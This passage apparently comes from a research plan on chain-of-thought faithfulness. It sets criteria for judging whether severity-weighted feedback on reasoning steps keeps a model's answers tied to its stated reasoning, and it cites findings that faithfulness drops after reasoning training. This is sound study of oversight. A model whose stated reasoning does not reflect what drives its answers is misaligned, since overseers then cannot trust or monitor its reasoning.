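The result should count as support only if the weighted arm also leads on at least two of the other three faithfulness tests and keeps its lead when the arms are equally accurate. It shouldn't count if the weighted arm leads only because its solutions became vaguer or its answers changed after harmless rewordings.

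*Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites evidence that answers follow altered steps less closely after training for reasoning, so faithfulness may fall below the starting model's in every arm. Only a smaller fall in the weighted arm than in the others would suggest that severity weighting had an effect.

The results of outcome-only training should be interpreted separately. If faithfulness falls in that arm but not in the arm that deducts the same amount for every error, the likely cause is the lack of feedback on the reasoning, and equal deductions might be enough to prevent the loss.
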